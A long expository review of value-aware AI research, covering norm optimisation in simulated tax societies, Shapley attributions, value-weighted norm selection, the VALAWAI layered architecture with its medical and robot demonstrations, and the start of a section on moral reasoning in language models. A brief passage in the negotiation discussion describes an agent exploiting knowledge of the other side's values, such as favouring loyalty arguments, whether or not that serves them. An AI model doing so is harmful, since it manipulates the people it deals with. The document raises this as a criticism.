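This formula gives every step the same weight, however likely it is. *Measuring Value Alignment* applies a similar formula to a self-driving car that can go from safe to unsafe (a drop of 0.2) and from unsafe to an accident (a drop of 0.4). A rule that allows fast driving when the car is safe scores about −0.22 on safety, and always driving slowly scores 0. The −0.22 score would be the same whether the accident happened on every second trip or once in a million trips. If a simulation uses accurate probabilities, running it many times avoids this problem because likely outcomes come up more often.

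### A simulated tax society

Montes and Sierra tried their method on 200 simulated people with random starting wealth between 0 and 100. At each step, the program ranks them by wealth and divides them into fifths. Each fifth has its own tax rate on wealth, but ten evaders always try to avoid paying. The tax office catches each attempt with a probability of at most 50%, and charges those it catches the tax plus a fine. The money collected grows by 5% and goes back to the population, with a set share for each fifth. The search adjusts 12 numbers: five tax rates, five shares, the chance of catching an evader and the size of the fine.

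The two values are equality, defined as above, and fairness, which here means that evaders should end up poor:

fairness = 2 × (fraction of evaders in the poorest fifth) − 1

A third target combines the two by multiplying their scores. If both scores are negative, the program makes the product negative too, so that failing on both values does not count as a success.

The search uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It starts with 100 random sets of rules and scores each one over 500 simulated runs of ten steps. It then repeatedly picks two sets at random and keeps the better one as a parent, mixes the numbers of two parents to produce new sets, and carries the best five over to the next round. These are the rules it found:

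| Target | Tax on each fifth, poorest to richest | Share returned to each fifth | Chance of catching an evader | Fine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 44% | 61% | 0.95 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% | 45% | 56% | 0.93 |
| Both, multiplied | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59% | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10% | 31% | 77% | 0.66 |

The equality rules tax everyone at fairly similar rates, so richer people pay more in absolute terms. They then return the money fairly evenly. A score of 0.95 corresponds to a Gini index of about 0.03, down from 0.33 at the start.

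Evaders who escape detection become rich, so the rules for fairness take most from the top two fifths and send 42% of the common fund to the middle fifth, where most people are honest. The poorest fifth pays almost nothing and receives only 2% of the fund, so evaders who land there stay there. But the poorest fifth always contains 40 people and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 honest people are stuck there too. The fairness score doesn't count them, so these rules score very well even though giving the poorest fifth so little would be hard to call fair.

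Montes and Sierra call these rules optimal, but their search stops once a score passes 0.9. The rules for equality and fairness are therefore the first the program found that scored above 0.9, and others might score higher. Some of the percentages also matter much less than others. For example, the fine is higher in the rules for equality than in those for fairness, but fines contribute almost nothing to equality.

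### Which norms make the difference

To measure how much each norm contributes, Montes and Sierra borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. A norm's Shapley value is the average improvement in the alignment score when the norm joins the others, over every order in which the norms could be introduced:

Shapley value of norm i = sum over all sets S of other norms of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ alignment(S with i) − alignment(S) ]

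Here n is the number of norms and |S| is the number of norms in S. For each of the tax society's four norms, the program compares the score with and without that norm for all eight combinations of the other three. To remove a norm, it resets that norm's numbers to a baseline at which wealth never changes. The baseline is no tax, equal shares of the fund for each fifth, no chance of catching evaders and no fine.

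| Norm | Contribution to equality | Contribution to fairness | Contribution to both, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Each column should add up to the total improvement over the baseline. The first two do, at 0.61 and 1.52. The third adds up to 0.83, but the reported improvement is 0.88, and that gap is too large to be due to rounding.

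A norm can raise the score in some combinations and lower it in others, and these effects may average to zero. The zero for tax rates in the last column therefore does not mean that a government could drop the tax without consequences. Montes and Sierra prove that zero means "no effect" only if adding a norm never lowers the score, and they find that this condition holds for the equality rules but not for the other two sets.

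They also conclude from the first column that inequality shrinks when the government collects taxes rather than when it redistributes them. The small example suggests that redistribution narrows the gap. After the 20% tax and before anyone gets money back, the four people have 8, 16, 24 and 32, and the Gini index is still 0.25. It falls when the money is shared equally. The Shapley value attributes the reduction to the tax because the baseline already includes equal sharing and lacks only money to share.

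The credit each rule gets depends on the baseline. Suppose the default were to give the whole fund to the richest person. Without a tax, the fund is empty and nobody's income changes, so this baseline also meets Montes and Sierra's condition. If the tax comes first, the richest person ends up with 52 and the equality score falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Equal sharing then raises it to 0.6. If equal sharing comes first, it changes nothing, and the tax then raises the score by 0.1. On average, the tax contributes (−0.2 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = −0.05 and sharing contributes (0.3 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.15. With equal sharing as the baseline, the tax would get the full 0.10 and sharing would get nothing, even though the rules and final incomes are the same. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that they have no systematic way to choose a baseline, so anyone who reports a Shapley value should also report the baseline.

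### When values conflict

Rules that serve one value may damage another. Montes and Sierra call a set of values compatible to degree d under a set of norms if every value scores at least d. The highest such d is therefore the lowest of the scores:

compatibility of the values under N = minimum over all values v of alignment(N, v)

They also ran the search again with this minimum as the target, which gives the last row here:

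| Rules | Equality | Fairness | Both, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Tuned for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Tuned for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Tuned for both, multiplied | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Tuned for the lower score | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The rules tuned for equality do badly on fairness, and most evaders end up as the richest people in the society. The rules tuned for fairness do much better on equality, but only because they make many honest people poorer. A government unsure which of the two values to pursue would lose less by tuning its rules for fairness, at least as this model defines fairness.

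The rules in the last two rows produce different societies, although the compromises look similar. Under the rules tuned for the lower score, people split into two groups, one with more than 50 units of wealth and one with less, and all the evaders are in the poorer group. The equality score is slightly higher than under the multiplied target, even though many people might find a divided society less equal. A single number for inequality cannot show whether wealth varies gradually or splits people into separate groups.

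The choice between these two compromises also depends on how the designer scales the scores. An equality score of 0.74 means a Gini index of 0.13, and a fairness score of 0.74 means that 87% of evaders are in the poorest fifth. The equal scores don't show that these outcomes are equally good. If the designer had defined equality as 1 − Gini index, which is just as simple, the last row would score 0.87 on equality and 0.74 on fairness. The row above it would score about 0.86 and 0.88, and would win because the lower of its two scores, 0.86, is higher than 0.74.

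### When people respond to the rules

In the tax society, ten people always evade and the other 190 always pay, whatever the tax rate or the fine. Montes and Sierra chose this to keep the example simple, but they expect the best norms to depend on how people make decisions.

The four-person example shows how much this can matter. Compare the 20% tax with a 50% tax, both shared out equally. Suppose that under the higher tax, either the top earner hides all their income or everyone earns 40% less:

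| Tax and response | Final incomes | Gini index | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 20%, no response | 13, 21, 29, 37 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 50%, no response | 17.5, 22.5, 27.5, 32.5 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 50%, top earner evades | 12.5, 17.5, 22.5, 47.5 | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| 50%, everyone earns less | 10.5, 13.5, 16.5, 19.5 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

If nobody changes their behavior in response, the 50% tax is best for equality. If the top earner evades it, it becomes worse than no tax, because they pay nothing and still collect a share of what the others pay. The best choice then depends on the tax rate at which the top earner starts to evade. If they would evade even the 20% tax, the Gini index under that tax would be 0.26, and having no tax would be best for equality.

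If everyone earns less under the 50% tax, its equality score stays just as high, but all four people are poorer than under the 20% tax. A designer who also cared about the poorest person's income would prefer the 50% tax if nobody responded (17.5 against 13) and the 20% tax if everyone earned less (13 against 10.5). Simulating people's responses would not help a designer who looked only at the Gini index, because the index depends only on each person's share of the total income.

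One remedy is to look for rules that people have reason to follow. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) simulate a population in which successful norms spread and unsuccessful ones die out, so that complying with the surviving norms is a rational choice for each agent. They tested this on simulated traffic, where drivers usually share an interest in avoiding collisions. Taxes are harder because people who evade them still benefit from what others pay.

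More recent work lets a program write the rules as well as set their numbers. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reports that finding even one conditional norm with a deadline that correctly separates good from bad behaviour is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and Niranjani (2026) use a language model to write and revise plain-English rules for other language-model agents that must survive in a simulated grid world. They rate each set of rules by a stability score from 0 to 1 that combines productivity, survival and conflict. Telling the agents to be "helpful, harmless, honest" scored 0.249, and rules that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote with knowledge of the score reached only 0.332.

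Kumar and colleagues conclude that a program can discover cooperative norms without anyone prescribing them. Nobody prescribed the wording of the rules, but the researchers decided in advance that survival and conflict would count towards the score. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules evolved this way with rules that the agents propose and vote on themselves. Before voting, the agents have to consider whether an amendment could have unintended consequences or be exploited.

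*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) also examines exploitation. Two factions of agents each follow their own rules, and a program alternates between the factions, improving one's rules against the other's latest version. This is a harder test than the tax society's, where the ten evaders never learn. A tax authority faces something similar when accountants study each new rule for loopholes.

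### Scoring rules by the actions they require

Researchers can also calculate alignment from judgements about actions, without simulation. In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) ask a decision maker to list possible norms, rank values, and note which norms promote which values. A program then picks the best combination of norms that neither conflict nor duplicate each other.

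One example is an airport border. One norm lets everyone cross freely, which promotes free movement. Six others promote safety: showing an ID, showing a passport, passing a security check, and three versions of a customs form (for everyone, for foreigners, or for locals). The decision maker ranks free movement above safety. The group's earlier method gave each safety norm a weight of 1 and the free movement norm a weight of 2, then added up the weights of the chosen norms. Requiring a passport, a security check and a form for everyone scored 3, while free crossing scored 2, so the method's output was the three controls.

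Serramia and colleagues consider this a mistake, because the less important value wins only by having more norms on its side. They therefore give each norm a weight larger than the total of all the norms ranked below it. Free crossing gets 7 and each of the six safety norms gets 1, so the program has to solve:

maximise 7x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ + x₇

Each xᵢ is 1 if the program selects norm i and 0 otherwise. If norms i and j conflict or duplicate each other, the program must satisfy xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1. Another constraint stops it from selecting both the form for foreigners and the form for locals, since together they would add up to the form for everyone. Free crossing now wins by 7 to 3.

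This respects the ranking but makes it absolute. No number of safety norms can outweigh free crossing, even if one of them would keep bombs off planes. Someone who ranks free movement first may only mean that it usually matters more. If the decision maker ranks the two values equally, the number of norms still decides the result, so the program chooses the three safety norms over the one for free crossing.

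A later version of the group's method uses numbers to express how strongly a value supports an action. For each value, people judge how praiseworthy it is to perform the action (a) and how praiseworthy it is not to perform it (b), both from −1 to 1. The method then calculates how far a norm promotes the value:

- **Requiring the action:** (a − b) ÷ 2
- **Permitting the action:** ε × (a − b) ÷ 2, where the designer picks ε between 0 and 1
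- **Forbidding the action:** −(a − b) ÷ 2

The alignment score of a set of norms is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the importance of the value. As before, the program chooses the highest-scoring set that contains no conflicts or duplicates.

Suppose a city considers requiring residents to declare their income. For fairness, declaring is worth 0.6 and not declaring is worth −1, so the requirement scores 0.8. For privacy, declaring is worth −0.4 and not declaring is worth 0.4, so it scores −0.4. If fairness counts twice as much as privacy, the total is 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2, and the city should require it. If privacy counts twice as much, the total is 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0, and the method favors neither choice. Neither total depends on how many residents obey the requirement.

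Adding up separate scores also ignores how norms help or hinder each other, except when they are incompatible. In the tax society, a fine has no effect unless the tax office catches someone. A simulation captures this, but a sum of judgements would give the fine its full score even if nobody ever paid it.

Montes and Sierra describe the work of Serramia's group as implicitly deontological, because the group takes the link between norms and values as given instead of testing it by results. The label fits the group's judgements about that link better than its optimisation, because the weighted sum being optimised lets support from other values make up for a rule that requires something wrong.

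The judgements can come from surveys, and the group tried this with answers to the 2017 European Values Study. They used two values, religion and permissiveness, to assess whether the law should permit or forbid adoption by same-sex couples and divorce. The recommended rules permitted both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and forbade both in Albania. These results usefully summarise majority opinion, but a couple in Albania could reasonably ask why other people's disapproval should decide whether they may adopt. The calculation also leaves out how the children fare.

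Simulation suits values that describe results, such as equality, when the rules contain adjustable numbers and researchers understand how people will respond. Judgements suit values that concern the act itself, such as respecting a patient's refusal. Using them is also more honest when nobody can build a believable simulation. A hospital could use both, first ruling out protocols that violate consent and then simulating the rest to see which shares out intensive care beds most fairly. For the second step, it would still need a measurable definition of fairness.

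### From the simulation to the world

Montes and Sierra do not present their tax society as a model of real tax policy. A simulation used to recommend real policy needs measures that capture the value, realistic enforcement, and simulated people who behave roughly as real people do. *Measuring Value Alignment* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested its formula empirically.

Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024), from the same institute in Barcelona, model something closer to a real city in *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* Their simulated residents have ages, incomes, rents and districts drawn from demographic data. The norms are real or proposed policies, which the team classified, with help from charities, by whether they discriminate against the poor. One adds 700 a month to the wealth of unemployed people who have paid contributions. Another fines people who sleep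 on the street or commit minor crimes. The project's design paper, *An Agent-Based Model for Poverty and Discrimination Policy-Making* (2023), lists a rule that fines people €100 to €600 for misusing public furniture, for example by sleeping on a bench.

Unlike the people in the tax society, these residents make choices. Each has needs such as food, shelter and friendship, which become more urgent the longer they go unmet. At every step, a resident picks the available action with the highest score:

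score of an action = sum over needs of (expected satisfaction × urgency × importance)

In the simulation, discrimination against the poor was linked to greater wealth inequality. The direction of this result is not very surprising, since the benefits add money to poor residents' accounts and the fines remove it. A simulation is more informative when people's reactions could reverse the obvious effect, as in the evasion example. Here, the formula for choosing actions has no term for an expected fine, so a fine can make residents poorer but cannot directly deter them. Supporters of such fines would say that their purpose is deterrence, but the model cannot be used to test whether they deter.

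The data also cover only part of the model. Aguilera and colleagues took residents' profiles from real statistics, but they tuned the parameters for residents' decisions by running preliminary trials and checking how wealth and behaviour developed. They measure the outcome by wealth alone, though they acknowledge that poverty has other dimensions. By this measure, a homeless person who gains 700 a month is better off even if they still cannot rent a flat.

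*Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025) addresses this last problem. The capability approach judges a policy by what people are actually able to do and be, such as living in a safe home or seeing a doctor, instead of by their income. The project is working with charities and other experts to build a simulation of homelessness based on this approach. It plans to use reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from the results of their actions. Measuring success by capabilities should come closer to what people mean by escaping poverty, although opportunities are harder to observe than income.

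Researchers have also used language models in tax simulations. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a planner based on a language model improved equality without a substantial loss of productivity. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model proposes tax rates for simulated workers, who adapt to them. The distribution of the workers' skills closely matches 2023 US census survey data. The language model's tax rates raised social welfare by 93% over current US rates, while a benchmark based on an economic formula for optimal taxes raised it by 114%.

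The match with census data shows that the simulated workers start out with realistic skills, but not that they would work less, move away or hire an accountant at the same tax rates as real Americans. The best tax depends heavily on those responses. The size of the gain is also hard to interpret, because a percentage change in welfare depends on where zero is on the welfare scale. A rise from 10 to 19 is a gain of 90%, but if 90 were added to every score, the same improvement would be a gain of 9%.

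## Assembling a value-aware system: the VALAWAI toolbox

The methods in the last two sections each do one job, such as scoring a treatment on autonomy or finding the tax rates that best serve equality. A working system also has to collect the facts, pass them to the right program and show somebody the result. The VALAWAI toolbox is a collection of small programs (components) that developers can connect to build such a system. Three components calculate the alignment scores, Shapley values and compatibility of values described in the previous section.

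The Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) coordinates VALAWAI, an EU-funded project, according to the European Innovation Council. Researchers at CSIC's AI institute in Barcelona work with Hospital del Mar on medical decisions, with Ghent University on robots and with Sony in Paris on social media. CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, the official report for October 2023 to March 2025, describes an initial software design and the first tools.

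VALAWAI's *Value Awareness* lists four abilities that a finished system needs: acquiring a value system from people or data, representing it in a form suited to reasoning, assessing whether behaviour fits it, and explaining behaviour in terms of it. People still decide which value system to adopt.

### Three layers of components

VALAWAI sorts components into three layers. C0 components sense and act, for example by reading emails or moving a robot. C1 components combine this information and make decisions, and norms govern what they do. C2 components hold the values and check the behaviour of the other two layers against those values.

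Suppose a social network uses the toolbox to moderate posts. A C0 component detects hate speech, a C1 component decides whether to suspend the author, and another C0 component carries out the suspension. The detector keeps flagging people who quote an insult to complain about it. A C2 component that represents fairness could change the detector's settings, connect the C1 component to a different detector that learns from user feedback, or send the C1 component a low fairness score and let that component decide how to respond.

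Components can adjust only those in lower layers, so C2 components can adjust C1 and C0 components, and C1 components can adjust C0 components. C2 components can also cut connections between the lower layers, but not the ones that carry information to and from C2. C2 components can affect the outside world only through C0.

Nothing in the system controls C2 except its values, which people currently choose by hand before it runs. This makes it clear who is responsible for the values, but no higher layer can catch a bad definition. If a C2 component's definition of autonomy leaves out the patient's wishes, the component will push the rest of the system towards that definition.

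Two C2 components may also conflict. One that represents safety might select a strict hate speech detector, while one that represents free expression selects a lenient one. VALAWAI is designed for components in the same layer to coordinate by exchanging information, but the two could keep switching the connection back and forth unless the designers also give them a rule for resolving conflicts. The architecture has a place for such a rule, but designers still have to choose it, as they did when moral theories conflicted over the care robot.

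### The message broker

A central program called the Master of VALAWAI (MOV) passes messages between components. When a component starts, it sends the MOV its name, type and version, along with a description of the messages it sends and accepts. The MOV checks this description and connects the component to others whose messages match. At a C2 component's request, the MOV can also notify it whenever two other components exchange a particular kind of message.

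Developers can therefore replace one detector with another without rewriting the rest of the system, and can run the components on different machines. The code is public, mostly under an open-source licence. The VALAWAI project acknowledges that the MOV is a single point of failure. If it stops, the values no longer influence anything, so a hospital's display would need to distinguish a missing score from a neutral one.

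The MOV matches the format of messages, but a number can still mean different things in two components. For instance, the hospital researchers' weighted sum for autonomy runs from 0 to 1, while VALAWAI's medical display runs from −1 to 1. Without a conversion, a team that broke all three autonomy norms would score 0, and the doctor would see a neutral result. VALAWAI's *Component Specification* lets developers state a number's range, such as 0 to 100 for accuracy in one example, but the description that the MOV sends back after registering a component has no field for the range.

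### What global workspace theory adds

The architecture is inspired by the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory of consciousness. The theory holds that many specialised processes in the mind work in parallel, mostly unconsciously, and compete for access to a shared workspace. Information becomes conscious when the process carrying it wins access and the information becomes available to all the others. For example, someone at a noisy party may ignore every conversation in the room until somebody mentions their name, which they can then remember, think about and respond to.

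The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed that the brain might do this through neurons whose long connections link its distant parts. When information becomes conscious, a subset of these neurons suddenly activates together and the rest are inhibited, an event Dehaene and Changeux call ignition.

VALAWAI's *Neural Models* maps the specialised processes to C0 and the workspace to C1, then adds C2 as a layer for reflection. It compares C0 and C1 to fast, intuitive thinking and C2 to slow, deliberate thinking. In places, the mapping follows the original theory only loosely. For example, the theory puts complex processing in the bottom layer, whereas VALAWAI allows C0 components to be simple sensors and leaves the complex work to C1.

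Wendell Wallach, Stan Franklin and Colin Allen had already applied Baars's theory to moral decisions in 2010, using Franklin's cognitive architecture LIDA. In their model, one process proposes an action and others can object to it or support it. If no objection reaches the workspace before a timer runs out, the agent acts. The care robot from the earlier sections might propose hiding the tablet, and a process that represents the consent rule might object. That objection can stop the robot only if it wins the competition for the workspace before the timer runs out.

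Competition seems to matter much less in VALAWAI's software than in *Neural Models*, which assumes that the outputs of different modules compete and the winner takes all. The MOV forwards a message along every matching connection, and the medical demonstration displays four value scores side by side. This suits medical ethics better than competition would, because principlism requires the doctor to weigh all four principles, and showing only the strongest one would hide the conflict that the doctor has to resolve.

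Without competition, the design is a modular system whose top layer monitors and adjusts the layers below. Engineers can build such a system without a theory of consciousness. Baars himself drew on blackboard systems, an AI design from the late 1960s in which separate programs read from and write to a shared data structure. Sierra also credits the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose robots used layered control. Neuroscience may still suggest useful mechanisms, such as a way to focus on one urgent problem when dozens of components raise alerts at once. Researchers could test whether competition helps by building two systems from the same components, one with competition and one without, and comparing their decisions.

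### One treatment plan from entry to scores

VALAWAI's *Demonstrations* presents two example applications, an email assistant and a planner for medical treatment. The planner uses simulated patients, and VALAWAI's *Patient Treatment UI* warns that it is not for clinical use. A treatment plan passes through it in four steps:

1. The doctor registers a patient, including facts such as age range, expected survival, pain and treatment level.
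2. The doctor enters a plan, and a C0 component sends out the planned actions with the patient's condition before treatment and the expected condition afterwards.
3. A C1 component checks each action against the hospital's treatment levels and returns "allow", "deny" or "unknown".
4. Four C2 components score the plan for beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, and the doctor sees the scores as bars from −1 to 1.

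VALAWAI's *NIT protocol manager* documents the third step with a sample message. The patient is under 20, has a complex chronic disease and is expected to live less than 12 months. The treatment level is 1, the only level at which the hospital accepts cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). The component allows the planned CPR. The sample also records that the patient is competent and informed, but that someone has coerced them. A check on treatment levels can reasonably leave out coercion, but the autonomy score should take it into account.

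The same message also shows a problem with scoring beneficence. The patient's expected condition after CPR is identical in every field to the condition before it. If the beneficence component used the simple subtraction from the hospital researchers' proposal, it would score CPR at 0, although the patient would die without it. The formula compares the patient before and after treatment, but the benefit of CPR is the difference between the patient's condition with it and without it. Any treatment that keeps a patient from getting worse without improving their condition would also score 0.

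The message can also hold only one expected outcome. Suppose a drug has a 60% chance of lowering a patient's pain from high to low, which is worth 1 point, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.6 points, but a doctor who enters the most likely outcome will see a score of 1.

The protocol check may also discourage doctors from using the value scores at all. *Patient Treatment UI* specifies that a denied action "must not be performed under any circumstances", but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues wanted their tool to help doctors decide when to follow or break a protocol. A planner that enforced the treatment levels would have denied the catheter in the hospital's recorded case, regardless of its autonomy and beneficence scores.

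Sierra calls the hospital tool a "value compass" and names Hospital San Pablo, also in Barcelona, as a second site. In his account, C2 can change the connections between C1 components so that only actions consistent with the values reach the doctor as suggestions. This gives the tool more power than displaying scores does, because a doctor who sees a low score can disagree with it, but can't dispute a judgement about an option that never appears.

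### Where the justice score comes from

VALAWAI's *C2* lists one component for each of the four principles and describes each component in a single sentence, without a formula. Three of the components could use the hospital researchers' formulas. The fourth covers justice, for which the 2024 hospital papers supply no norms, so its developers must have chosen their own rule, even if only as a placeholder.

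The treatment message describes only one patient, which limits what that rule can be. If two patients with identical records need the last intensive care bed, the justice component receives the same message whichever patient gets it, and has to return the same score. It could detect unfairness between patients only if it kept a record of other treatments or had access to the hospital's files.

The component could instead apply a fixed rule to a single patient, such as subtracting points for intensive care when the patient is likely to die within a year. This would be easy to compute, but it would measure how efficiently the hospital uses its beds, which some people would call justice and others discrimination against the dying. The component could also score a treatment by whether it matches the patient's assigned level, on the grounds that patients at the same level should get the same care.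 This would largely repeat the protocol check, and it would miss any unfairness in how the hospital assigns the levels.

Doctors cannot tell which of these rules produced a score, because the message delivering it contains only the treatment's identifier, the name of the value and a number. A doctor who sees a justice score of −0.5 therefore has no reasoning to discuss or dispute. The plan also gets one score per value even if it includes several actions, so a doctor who sees a low score cannot tell which action to reconsider. VALAWAI originally envisaged a tool that would evaluate each action and explain its recommendations. It would also have covered other patient values, such as privacy, and hospital values, such as cost-effectiveness.

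Sierra argues that the architecture meets his three conditions for awareness. In his view, the flow of data gives the system access to its representations and lets it express them, while C2's control over connections keeps the representations coherent and sound. Changing connections may stop two components from contradicting each other, but it cannot supply a missing definition of a value. If nobody has specified what justice means for a treatment plan, the four-bar display makes the system look more aware than it is.

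### Email, robots and social media

The email assistant helps people write and answer emails. VALAWAI's *C0* describes one component that reads an email account and another that sends messages. VALAWAI presents the assistant as an example of how developers can use the architecture, not as a test of whether people write better emails with it.

Work on the robots has involved more research with people. In *Values in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme describe a focus group in which people aged 15 to 29 with no experience of robots discussed having one at home. The participants saw it mainly as a tool for chores and worried most about safety and privacy. Abbo and Belpaeme also reviewed two decades of research on human-robot interaction and grouped the 26 recurring concerns they found, such as people growing attached to a robot, under eight values. Sierra describes the resulting robot as a companion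 for older people at home, whose concerns may differ from those of the focus group.

Abbo and Belpaeme planned to use language models in the robot's C2 layer to interpret the situation and work out which values are at stake. They had tested several models and found that some aligned with Western values more closely than others. They also acknowledged that the models do not reason in a way that anyone can verify, and considered using a formal model of values instead. The choice affects whether the robot counts as value-aware. If C2 contains only the word "dignity" and a language model that interprets it, the meaning of the value is inside the language model, where neither the designer nor the user can inspect it.

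Abbo and Belpaeme left the complete architecture and the user studies to later work. CORDIS reports six interactions with a Furhat robot (a talking head with a projected face) whose dialogue system combined language with live vision. They tested whether a robot can use what it sees in a conversation, which does not require it to represent any values.

Sierra reports that the Ghent robot converses with people while respecting their dignity and privacy, and that it can detect when they move from talking about hobbies and routines to personal memories or health. He takes this change as a sign of growing trust. It also puts privacy at greater risk, because the user is now revealing things they might not want recorded. A test of the robot's value awareness could check whether it then becomes more careful about what it stores and repeats.

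For social media, the toolbox has components that prepare tweets for analysis, detect their topics and identify moral foundations in posts about immigration. According to CORDIS, adding moral values separated viewpoints on immigration more finely, which should help recommend posts from the other side that are close to a user's own moral profile. The clustering does not show whether such posts make people less hostile.

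In Sierra's account of this application, C2 evaluates the tweets against the system's internal values and corrects C1's classifications where necessary. This could bias the system's measurements of other people's values, because its labels may reflect its own values instead of those expressed in the tweets. Researchers could check for this by having people label a sample of tweets and comparing the system's accuracy before and after the corrections.

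Sierra also imagines a negotiation between agents for a university that wants open access to research results and a company that wants to protect its intellectual property. The university's agent infers what the company values from its insistence on confidentiality, and proposes keeping the results secret for 12 months before publishing them. The same ability could help an agent manipulate people. Sierra suggests that if the other side responds well to arguments about loyalty, C2 could favour proposals that emphasise long-term commitment. An agent could do this whether or not the commitment is good for the other side, so an agent that is aware of someone's values will not necessarily respect them.

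### Measuring awareness in bits

The project has also proposed ways to measure awareness. The most technical is conditional mutual information, which CORDIS lists as a measure of how well components are integrated and how much each contributes to awareness. It expresses how much one component's output reveals about another's, given the output of a third:

I(X; Y | Z) = sum over all x, y, z of p(x, y, z) × log₂ [ p(x, y | z) ÷ (p(x | z) × p(y | z)) ]

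The result is in bits, and 1 bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin. Suppose a moral signal X is "harmful" when the coin lands heads and "harmless" when it lands tails. A second component receives the signal and outputs Y, and a third outputs an unrelated value Z, such as the time of day. Because Z contains no information about the other two, the calculation can leave it out.

If the second component copies the signal, the outputs are either both "harmful" or both "harmless", each with a probability of 0.5. If the outputs were independent, each of these combinations would have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score is therefore 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25) = 1 bit.

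A component that reverses the signal, labelling every harmful act harmless and every harmless act harmful, also produces two combinations with a probability of 0.5 each. The calculation is identical, so it also scores 1 bit. Other components show how little the score has to do with being right:

| What the component does | Correct labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the signal | 100% | 1 bit |
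| Reverses the signal | 0% | 1 bit |
| Copies it 90% of the time, otherwise reverses it | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Reverses it 90% of the time, otherwise copies it | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Always outputs "harmful" | 50% | 0 bits |

The measure tracks integration rather than moral correctness, so a component that is wrong every time scores nearly twice as high as one that is right 90% of the time.

The third component, Z, can also change the score. If Z is already a perfect copy of the signal, a second copy adds no information and scores 0. An engineer who removed every component that scored 0 might therefore remove a backup safety check that would be needed if the first one failed. A score of 0 is still a good reason to check whether anything in the system uses the component's output.

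CORDIS lists the moral alignment of norms as a separate measure, so the project does not rely on conditional mutual information to show that a system behaves well. But the name "contribution to awareness" overstates what conditional mutual information measures, since a component can maximise it by reversing every moral judgement. Sierra's definition of awareness requires a coherent representation that people can understand, and conditional mutual information measures neither the coherence of a representation nor whether people understand it.

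Another measure uses language models to assess the values of social robots, so it inherits the language model's values, which Abbo and Belpaeme found to vary from model to model. A further measure asks users how value-aware a system seems. CORDIS notes at the start of its report that users often attribute value awareness to AI systems that do not have it, so a high rating could mean either that the system is value-aware or that it only sounds value-aware.

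### From demonstration to validation

Sierra writes that the applications are more than prototypes and that, as proofs of concept, they validate the theoretical framework. A proof of concept can show that a system can be built. The medical planner, for example, has a published message format, a working division of labour between components and a display that a doctor could read. This is evidence that the architecture is feasible, but not that its value judgements are correct or that using it improves decisions.

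The published results are limited. According to CORDIS, by March 2025 researchers had done initial data collection and focus groups for the three applications but were still setting up the experiments on the harms of existing AI systems. Sierra's 2026 chapter explains how the robot and the hospital tool work but gives no figures for their effect on anyone's decisions. For social media, it reports that progressive and conservative users cluster around different moral foundations.

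That finding is little evidence for the architecture, because a single text classifier could produce it without any C2 component changing how the others work. The six conversations with the robot have the same limitation. VALAWAI's distinctive claim is that a system behaves better when a layer that represents values can adjust the rest of it. Researchers could test this by running the same system on the same cases with C2's control switched on and off. People who do not know which version made which decision would then need to judge the cases where the two differ.

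## Guiding language models by moral theories and testing their judgement

The programs in earlier sections follow rules and formulas that somebody wrote out in full. A language model can instead take a moral theory as ordinary text, because its training data includes plenty of moral philosophy. Designers don't have to define words like "harm" or "competent". However, they can't inspect the model's definitions of those words, so they mostly have to test its answers.

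### Putting a theory into a language model

The simplest method is to put an instruction in the prompt. A designer might tell the care robot's model to judge each case by care ethics, which centres on empathy and on people's duties to those who depend on them. Anyone can change such an instruction in a minute. However, the model may use the theory's terms without applying the theory, for example by describing hiding the tablet as "caring" without taking into account how the woman would feel about it.

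Designers can also add a second pass, in which the same model or another one is told to correct anything in the first draft that violates a list of values. If the draft recommends hiding the tablet and the list includes respect for refusals, the second pass should remove that advice. This at least doubles the number of requests and only covers the values on the list. If the same model does both passes, it may also repeat the misunderstanding that produced the draft.

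A third method is to train the model on examples of reasoning that follows the theory, so that it reasons this way without instructions in the prompt. This allows shorter prompts, but a hospital that wanted to replace care ethics with principlism would have to retrain the model instead of editing the prompt.

Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested instructions and training, but not a second pass.

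### How much the prompts helped

Chakraborty and colleagues gave 12 open models, with between 3 billion and 123 billion parameters, moral cases with two possible verdicts. The cases came from four datasets:

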